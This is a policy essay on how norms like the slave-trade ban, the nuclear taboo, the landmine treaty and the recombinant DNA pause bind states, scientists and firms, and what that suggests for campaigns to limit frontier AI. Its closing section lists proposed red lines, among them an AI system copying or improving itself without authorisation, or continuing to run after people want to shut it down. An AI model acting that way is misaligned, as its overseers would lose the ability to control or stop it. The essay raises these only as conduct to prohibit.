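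Moral authority was not sufficient to end the slave trade, though the campaign probably could not have started without it. Quakers and evangelicals made the trade a political issue, and an electoral bargain won them the support of a government with the strongest navy in the world. In an equivalent for frontier AI, the United States would restrict its own leading developers and then spend decades pressing other countries to do the same.

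Today no government defends the slave trade, and a minister who proposed reviving it would cause disbelief rather than debate. Forced labour and trafficking still exist, but those who profit from them have to hide. The norm against the slave trade is about as deeply internalized as any in international politics, even though many of the states that first accepted it did so under threat.

### The nuclear taboo

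No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a prohibition so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. If she is right, the taboo is a remarkable case of internalization, because the weapons are extremely powerful and states that had them have sometimes been losing wars and still not used them.

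#### Tannenwald's case studies

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Tannenwald compares American decisions in four wars. She finds no taboo in 1945, when leaders largely assumed that they would use the bomb once it was ready.

By the Korean War of 1950–53, officials had begun to feel constrained about using atomic weapons. When President Truman said in November 1950 that the use of the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington to object. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained about the "false distinction" that set atomic weapons apart from others and wanted to break it down. His complaint suggests that the distinction was already influencing people.

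In Vietnam, the United States accepted defeat by an enemy that had no nuclear weapons rather than use its own. During the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked General Colin Powell to look into nuclear options against Iraqi troops. Powell wrote in his memoirs that he told Cheney they were not going to let that genie loose. He had the study done anyway, showed Cheney the result and then had it destroyed.

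The sequence fits a norm that started as an outside constraint and became part of how officials thought. But each case has other explanations. In Korea there were few good targets, and American commanders wanted to save their limited stock of bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Powell's study found that seriously damaging even one Iraqi division dispersed in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Some scholars therefore call non-use a tradition rather than a taboo, and think it is kept up partly for reputation.

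#### What Americans tell pollsters

One way to tell whether people are following a taboo or weighing consequences is to change the consequences and see whether they change their minds. As Washington Monthly's *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011) explains, beliefs about a true taboo should not shift easily when breaking it becomes more useful.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory and varied how likely nuclear and conventional weapons were to destroy it. When both were equally likely to succeed, about one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Many of those who objected seemed to worry mainly that an American nuclear strike would set a precedent for other countries to use nuclear weapons against the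 United States or its allies. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), a later experiment, recreated the choice of 1945 in an invented news story. In the story, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 620 Americans in July 2015, according to Truthout's *Survey reveals public support for nuclear strikes*.

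In one version, the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and the invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 per cent supported the bombing. When the civilian death toll was two million, almost 60 per cent still approved. Different people read each version, so the groups were small and the survey could easily have missed a modest drop in support, but it is very unlikely to have missed the collapse one would expect if killing two million civilians were unthinkable.

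Other experiments suggest that this tolerance is not limited to Americans or to attacks by one's own country. Writing in Lawfare, a researcher reported that between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents to surveys in the United States and India supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was launching the attack. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

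#### Elites and the public

The experiments weaken claims about the public more than they weaken Tannenwald's case studies, which are mostly about presidents and their advisers. A norm can be strong among the few hundred people who make a decision and weak among everyone else. Officials spend years working with war plans, allied governments and lawyers, whereas survey respondents consider the question for a few minutes. The Iran scenario also left out the debate that a real proposal would start. Washington Monthly notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no opinion, and that real foreign policy elites would probably speak out.

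*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, argues that this research is wrong to treat rational and normative restraint as rivals, because a reason of one kind can depend on the other. For example, the fear of setting a precedent is a calculation, but it makes sense only if other governments currently regard nuclear use as off limits and might stop doing so.

Still, the surveys cast doubt on one support for the taboo. Tannenwald attributes American restraint in the 1950s partly to leaders who did not share the taboo but feared what others would think of them. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously restrain a president considering nuclear weapons during a war. If so, the norm depends heavily on a small group of officials and officers whom a leader can replace.

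### The return of the landmine

The landmine treaty makes a norm's decline easier to see, because states must announce their withdrawal. After winning the ban in the 1990s, campaigners had good reason to think it was becoming permanent. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines.

Even some governments outside the treaty changed their conduct. The United States never joined, but it stopped producing mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It also became the world's largest funder of mine clearance.

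#### Five withdrawals

The trouble began on Russia's borders. In March 2025 the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. All five gave formal notice that summer, and each exit took effect six months later:

| Country | Notice of withdrawal | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
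| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to start producing mines again. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographic limits on American forces' use of mines, reversing a 2022 policy.

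The treaty had 166 parties before the exits. It lost five and gained Lebanon, leaving 162, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The loss is small in number, but the five had some of the strongest military reasons of any member to want mines, so they were a better test of the norm than the many countries that face no threat of invasion.

All five had also joined fairly late, between 2003 and 2012, when most countries were already members. Late joiners of the kind Granovetter described may have less conviction to keep them committed when circumstances change. However, all five are also close to Russia, so the effect of joining late can't be separated from the effect of geography.

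#### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine's case is harder because Ukraine belongs to the treaty and is at war with Russia, which does not belong to it and has used mines on a far larger scale than Ukraine has. In late June 2025 Ukraine announced that it had decided to withdraw, but the treaty does not let a state leave during an armed conflict. In July it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead.

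The other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty in December 2025, affirming that the treaty does not allow suspension. As of August 2026 Ukraine had not submitted a formal notice of withdrawal, according to *Ukraine* by Mine Action Review, an organisation that tracks mine clearance. Ukraine thus remains legally bound by the treaty, though it openly does not follow it. Mine Action Review says Ukraine is committing the most serious violations in the treaty's history by using, producing and stockpiling mines.

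#### How the other parties reacted

The withdrawals drew some disapproval, which is evidence that the norm still exists. At their meeting in December 2025, the remaining parties expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak. MAG, the mine-clearing charity that helped to lead the original campaign, asked the departing states to keep respecting the norm after they left. But some delegations said they understood the security concerns.

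The departing governments justified their withdrawal by citing the security situation in their region and blaming Russia, and they waited out the notice period. This does not protect anyone from their mines, but it differs from treating mines as ordinary weapons that need no explanation. In those countries, the norm seems to have changed from a habit back into a subject of argument.

Casualties are also rising for other reasons. Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar had the most casualties, followed by Syria, where people were returning to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government. Neither country had joined the treaty, so an increase in casualties does not by itself show that members have stopped obeying it.

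### Do norms last only while they suit the powerful?

Realists argue that states follow a moral rule while it demands little of them and drop it when it threatens their security, and that powerful states decide which rules the others must accept. Kaufmann and Pape explain that this leaves little room for moral action that requires sacrifice. A realist state should avoid offending any power that might matter in a future war. It should give up an advantage only if every important rival does so too and bears an equal share of the burden, because any rival that stays out would gain on the rest.

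Constructivists, who study how ideas shape what states want, reply that interests are not fixed. Slave trading was once an ordinary British business interest, but two generations later British governments treated suppressing it as a matter of national prestige. Nothing about the sugar or shipping trades dictated that change. They add that a violation doesn't show that a norm doesn't exist, just as a burglary doesn't show that there is no norm against theft.

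This reply risks being unfalsifiable if it treats obedience as evidence that a norm works and disobedience as evidence that the norm is under strain. Kaufmann and Pape make the related complaint that constructivists have mostly studied norms that require little sacrifice from states. A fair test needs cases in which a norm clearly conflicts with a state's interests, such as the slave trade and the recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty.

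Realism has difficulty explaining Britain's abolition of the slave trade. Britain dominated the trade, gave it up alone, lost ground to its competitors and quarrelled with France and the United States over it. Kaufmann and Pape considered whether Britain was trying to weaken rival sugar producers or gain naval bases, and found little evidence for either. But realists can fairly point out that the norm spread because the strongest naval power decided to spread it. Weaker countries such as Brazil were not free to take their time weighing the moral argument.

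The landmine withdrawals largely support the realists. Fear of a Russian invasion outweighed the treaty. But the five states that left were small or medium-sized, and most great powers had never joined. The five also acted later than a pure calculation of interest would suggest. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, but they gave notice only in 2025. The norm may have delayed them, though they may also have needed time to conclude that American protection was less certain.

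Nuclear non-use does not settle the dispute. The United States held back in wars against opponents that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, which deterrence alone does not easily explain. But using the bomb would have alarmed allies and encouraged other countries to build their own, so a prudent government with no moral scruples might also have held back.

The realist objection therefore does not hold in every case, but it is a useful warning. Norms can outlast the interests they conflict with, and a powerful state will occasionally make large sacrifices for one. They are weakest when a government believes that keeping them could endanger the country's survival, and even the strongest legal wording does not change that. Ukraine, for example, is using landmines although the landmine treaty forbids them "under any circumstances".

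## Campaigns that bound scientists and companies

The campaigns against landmines and the slave trade succeeded mainly by changing what governments did. Companies and researchers build frontier AI, so campaigns that changed the conduct of scientists and firms are closer precedents. In some of these campaigns, the people calling for restraint did the work they wanted to restrain, so they knew the subject and observers could see that they were giving something up.

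### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that carries tumour genes to other DNA. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that the product could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in the laboratory but that also lives in the human gut. Berg was not certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

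By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had found a way to insert foreign genes into bacteria, which then copied them. Biologists call DNA combined from different sources recombinant. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

A year later Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although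 they had as much to gain as anyone from carrying on. (They did not give up every advantage. Stanford applied for a patent on their technique that November, during the pause.)

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes compliance as universal. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, likewise knew of no violations during the voluntary phase. The request was narrow and came from leaders of the field, several of whom had won or would win Nobel prizes. Scientists would also have gained little from a secret violation, because they get credit only for experiments they publish.

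The pause was also short. In February 1975 about 150 people, including 60 from outside the United States and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

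Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. But most biologists could go back to work if they took precautions, which probably made the agreement much easier to accept than a longer pause.

### How research funding made the rules stick

In the spring of 1976, Donald Fredrickson was director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that funds most American biomedical research. By then, according to his account in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the voluntary Asilomar agreements were already "losing their hold on the scientists." Some communities were also threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves.

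NIH (1976) issued its guidelines on 23 June, and they applied immediately to its own laboratories and to everyone who received its grants or contracts. They added detail to the Asilomar levels. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were not law, but NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose the same rules on the scientists they funded.

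The first known breach came within a year, at the University of California, San Francisco. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that NIH's advisory committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich had apparently not understood the difference. His laboratory learned in early February that the carrier was uncertified, but he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior and less safe. The laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which a journalist at *Science* revealed in September. Investigators recommended no further action.

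NIH was much harsher with Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission from his university or NIH. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain research proposals, including any request for NIH money. One appeal over the affair, *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), concerned $162,283 that NIH had withheld.

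Cline's case shows that funding conditions can bind a scientist even when he works abroad. He had treated his patients in Israel and Italy, but the guidelines applied to any experiment with molecules that federal money had helped to create, and his university had promised to follow federal rules on human subjects wherever its staff worked. NIH could therefore enforce these rules without help from an Israeli or Italian court.

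#### The gap for private research

A company that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines. The Asilomar participants had foreseen serious problems if industry used the technique on a large scale. In July 1976, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the rules to private research. In 1977, a committee of federal agencies concluded that doing so would require a new law.

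Congress never passed a law regulating recombinant DNA research. Members introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some local governments did act. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, temporarily halted the research within the city.

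Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). They may have hoped to avoid legislation, and they relied on scientists who had learned the rules at universities. But a firm that wanted NIH to review its work had to submit commercial secrets, which the agency had only limited power to protect.

The danger turned out to be small, so voluntary compliance was never tested against a serious one. Experts on infection thought it very unlikely that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic, and Fredrickson regretted that they had not been consulted sooner about the guidelines. NIH relaxed the rules repeatedly, and in 1981 it exempted research with that strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but NIH kept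 them mandatory for the institutions it funded.

The recombinant DNA case is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to stop before anyone is hurt, but weaker evidence that they would accept limits for decades or at great expense. NIH also had more financial control over biologists than any government agency has over frontier AI developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

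### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. Governments set limits on it long before anyone could do it reliably. By the 1990s, according to Cook-Deegan, Germany had made it a crime and Britain's licensing authority had no power to allow it. In the United States, the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy stated that it would "not at present entertain proposals". The committee deliberately included "at present" so that it could change its mind.

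The invention of CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made the prospect much more realistic in the 2010s. *The rise of the ethical license*, by Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, described a slowly emerging international consensus that basic research should continue but clinical use should wait until researchers had thoroughly examined the risks and benefits.

Patent owners also helped to enforce this consensus. By September 2016, the Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre that holds important CRISPR patents, had ruled out human germline editing, which includes heritable editing, in its biomedical licences, according to its *Institutional policies on IP licensing*. A company that breaks such a condition risks losing technology it needs for its other products. But universities and non-profits don't need a written licence to use the tools for research, according to the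 institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*.

#### He Jiankui's breach

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, though there is still no proof that the edits protect the twins. Scientists widely denounced him as a rogue. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences said it opposed any reproductive use of embryo editing that violated laws or ethical norms and lacked full scientific evaluation.

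China's guidelines discouraged research on viable embryos but set no explicit penalties, as Harvard University's *Arrival of Gene-Edited Babies* notes. A Chinese court found He Jiankui guilty of illegal medical practice, a more general offence, and sentenced him to three years in prison. The speed and breadth of the condemnation suggest that a norm already existed, but it did not prevent the breach. The children may pass on the genetic changes regardless of his punishment.

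The affair led to stronger demands. In March 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use. The organisers of an international summit in London in 2023 said that the evidence on safety and efficacy and the public debate were both incomplete. In May 2025, two scientific societies and an industry association called for a ten-year moratorium. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

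#### The law and the new companies

As of November 2026, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision. Donrich Thaldar, a legal scholar, argued there that the constitutional protection of reproductive autonomy should cover heritable editing.

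In the United States, the barrier is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has added to federal spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering proposals for clinical studies with edited embryos, so nobody can lawfully start a pregnancy with one. The barrier would lapse if Congress left the passage out even once.

Several companies now hope to edit embryos. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether editing can be safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap Bio, which wants to make genetic technology as common as eyeglasses, has raised the possibility of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Manhattan Genomics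 closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026), a critical account, reports that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal limits.

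These companies talk about safety and ethics, which implies that they expect the public to hold them to a standard, but their interest in other countries suggests that they also know how to avoid it. The technology is also improving. Researchers recently tried a newer form of CRISPR on human embryos, and the results show both its power and its limitations, according to The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies*.

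The difficulty of checking an edited embryo may have held companies back as much as any rule. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others. A laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't confirm that the rest were edited correctly without destroying the embryo.

Medicine has also given up little by following the norm so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that editing might help in fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The larger market would be for enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued that treating disease offered hardly any benefit and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. He thought a well-funded group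 working abroad could probably produce a pregnancy within 12 to 24 months. If enough parents come to want enhancement, the norm will be much harder to uphold than it has been so far.

### The infant formula code

The infant formula campaign targeted companies selling an ordinary, profitable consumer product. In the early 1970s, doctors and aid workers warned that companies were promoting powdered milk to mothers in poor countries who often lacked clean water and over-diluted the powder to make it last. Babies who might have lived on breast milk fell ill and died. The British charity War on Want set out the case in a 1974 pamphlet, *The Baby Killer*.

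A Swiss group translated the pamphlet under the title "Nestlé Kills Babies", and Nestlé sued for libel. Nestlé won in 1976, but the judge imposed only small fines and told the company to reconsider its marketing. The trial gave the campaigners far more publicity than the pamphlet could have. Blaming one firm also gave the public a way to act on a problem with many causes. Activists in Minneapolis started a boycott of Nestlé in July 1977, and churches and other groups in several countries joined it.

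In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a code that ruled out advertising breast-milk substitutes to the public and giving free samples to mothers. The vote was 118 to 1, with the United States opposed and three abstentions. The code was a recommendation, so it created no legal duty for Nestlé or any government. The pressure on Nestlé came from a boycott, which its organisers ended in 1984 after the company promised to follow the code. Other campaigners launched a new boycott in 1988, accusing the company of breaking that promise.

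The code is legally binding only in countries that write it into their own law. By WHO's 2024 count, 146 of its 194 member states had done so at least in part, but only 33 had laws that substantially matched the code. Companies have moved much of their promotion online. They also advertise milks for older children in packaging that resembles that of their infant formula. In a WHO and UNICEF survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries, published in 2022, about half said that formula companies had targeted them with marketing.

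The code changed what companies can openly defend, and in some countries what they can lawfully do. But a boycott is hard to sustain for decades, and companies always had a commercial reason to break the rules, so campaigners had to keep monitoring the industry long after the vote in Geneva. The same problem is likely with any promise that costs an AI company sales.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

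The most recent call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that are mirror images of each other. All known organisms use the same form for their proteins, and likewise for their DNA, but a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

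The scientists thought that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. Like Cohen and Boyer in 1974, she gave up work that she was asking others to forgo.

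Discussion soon spread beyond the original group. Scientists debated the risks at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. Researchers still disagree about how early in the process a limit should apply. Some would restrict steps such as building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells, while others fear that this would block useful work.

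Of the cases so far in this section, this one is closest to what campaigners against superintelligence want, because scientists identified a possible catastrophe and asked colleagues not to build what could cause it. But they asked when no company had a product to protect and few laboratories had to change their plans. Frontier AI developers already earn large revenues from their models, and each new model is a step towards the next one.

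### Levers on firms and professions

The campaigns relied on different kinds of pressure, and each kind misses some people:

| Lever | Who can use it | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Public agencies and foundations | Anyone with enough private money |
| Patent licences | Owners of a technology that others need | Users who need no licence, and everyone once the patent expires |
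| Consumer pressure | Campaigners and the public | Firms without a well-known brand |
| Professional standing | Colleagues, journals and employers | People who find admirers and money elsewhere |
| Criminal law | Governments | People who can move the work abroad |

Funders lose their influence if they withdraw altogether. Around 1980 the US government disbanded the board that had to approve federally funded research on in vitro fertilisation, so federal funding stopped. Private clinics carried on, using patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that this had deprived the government of its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. An agency that refused to fund any work on advanced AI could lose its influence in the same way.

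Patent owners can act faster than a legislature and set licensing conditions that apply to customers in many countries. The white paper *Role of Patents and Licensing in the Governance of Human Genome Editing*, written in connection with a WHO committee, treats such conditions as a possible form of governance. But no voter or court chose the Broad Institute's conditions, and a different owner might drop them. In AI, a company that supplies scarce chips or computing power could set similar conditions for the developers who depend on it.

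Professional standing matters most to people who have nowhere else to seek approval. Berg's colleagues all wanted the respect of the same small community. The people who gathered in Berkeley in 2025 could look for approval outside their profession. The physicist Stephen Hsu told them that future historians would highlight their meeting as a moment when humans took control of their own evolution. Someone who believes that may take criticism from a national academy as a compliment. AI researchers who expect to cure diseases or transform the economy may be similarly hard to shame.

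Criminal law can reach people who don't care what colleagues think, but legislators have to describe in advance what they are forbidding. Cook-Deegan gives the example of a technique to help women avoid passing on diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Germany's ban would have blocked the technique, although the lawmakers had other dangers in mind and the ban did not appear to protect anyone from a particular harm. The American committee could have reviewed the proposal. He preferred case-by-case judgment, which is easier to adapt to new technology but depends on regulators who are willing to say no.

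## Who is campaigning for limits on frontier AI, and what they have won

Campaigners for limits on frontier AI include clergy, academics, retired officials, trade unions and a few full-time activist groups. Some want companies to respect ethical principles, while others want a ban on superintelligence. Governments have so far been much more willing to endorse the milder demands. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 were asking colleagues to stop, and NIH could later withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Most campaigners for limits on AI have no such leverage over developers.

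### The Vatican's move from principles to institutions

The Holy See began with a statement of principles, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's bioethics body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, launched in February 2020. It lists six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister signed it at the start. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions, including Buddhism and Hinduism, signed in Hiroshima in 2024.

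The Rome Call has attracted more varied support than most campaign documents on AI, but it was also easy to sign. A company could endorse all six principles without cancelling a product, and nobody inspects or penalises signatories. It was closer to what Finnemore calls a principle than to a norm. Pope Francis came nearer to a norm in June 2024, when he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That statement rules out a particular act, so others can tell when an army has violated it.

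#### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* addressed the treatment of workers in the industrial revolution. He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later.

Leo used it to argue for regulation, which technology companies were then urging the White House to oppose. He also criticised the concentration of computing power in the hands of private corporations and billionaires (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He asked for AI development to slow down, according to the Associated Press report *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (ABC News, 2026). In paragraphs 97 and 104 he discusses people's responsibility for how AI develops, which in his view includes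 refusing some of its applications.

The best-known passage is in paragraph 110, where Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed", a word he applies to more than weapons. When he returned to it in October, he began with people whose names appear on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, and warned that officials may come to treat them as mere data. He concluded that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and accountable human control. A drone that picks its own targets would not meet this standard, and software that decides who gets detained might not either.

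Leo also writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (quoted in Weirton Daily Times, *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed*, 2026). This resembles the demand for a ban on superintelligence, but his concern is different. He sees the essence of humanity as the capacity for relationship and love, which he does not think a machine has, however well it performs on tests. Campaigners against superintelligence worry about what a very capable system might do, whether or not it can love.

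#### The launch and what followed

Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical himself, which popes do not usually do, in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May, together with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he thanked Olah for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together". He said the encyclical "was born from listening" to enthusiastic technology leaders as well as worried parents and teachers, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026).

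The day after signing the encyclical, Leo also set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026). In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the commission is a platform inside an existing organisation, with contacts that a new campaign group would need years to build. In July Leo sent a message to the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. In August he told the International Catholic Legislators Network that AI was "one of the defining questions of our age".

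On 28 September, a reporter on the papal plane asked Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. President Trump had called such fears a "hoax". Leo replied that the concerns many experts had raised were not "fake news" and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen", as ABC News reported. He added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to discuss the problem together, which is a much weaker request than asking for a ban.

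Leo went further in his speech of 30 October, telling a meeting at the Vatican that the world already knows many of the right ethical principles but lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He asked for common standards, independent oversight and clear ways of holding people accountable. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reported that he called this the "most urgent" challenge. The Vatican's Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), has the slightly weaker "forse quella più urgente" ("perhaps the most urgent"). His argument is an implicit criticism of documents like the Rome Call, which supply principles but leave others to build the institutions.

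In the speech's most specific request, Leo encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. On frontier models, he described the kind of institution he wanted but did not propose a limit on what companies may build.

### Support from other faiths

Other religious groups have tended to join broad coalitions rather than issue a text of comparable weight. Two prominent American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous.

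The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, which asks for humans to stay in charge of AI. Their co-signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Few of these organisations would agree on abortion or taxes. Quakers campaigning against the slave trade needed evangelical allies with seats in Parliament, and an American campaign on AI similarly needs people whom both parties will listen to.

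The encyclical also found readers outside Christianity. *Why I'm vibing with the pope's first big statement* (Fox, 2026), published in the Jewish newspaper The Forward, called it a testament to the beauty of humanity and asked whether religion was back in vogue. Warm reviews like this show that a papal text can reach people who don't accept papal authority, but they don't commit any other religious body to a rule.

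### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Scientists and former politicians made a more precise demand, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in September 2025 at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI organised the call, and more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed it. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, former Irish president Mary Robinson, former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's head of security. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, also signed.

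The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They deliberately left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats, and the organisers only gave examples. Some concern uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation, or continuing to run when people have lost control and want to shut them down. Leaving the list open made signing easier but left it unclear what would count as a breach.

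When a reader regretted that the text did not mention human extinction, the organisers replied that they had hesitated over the word for a long time. They left it out because it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. "Losing meaningful human control" described the step before most of the worst outcomes, and early signatories told them that policymakers found it more concrete.

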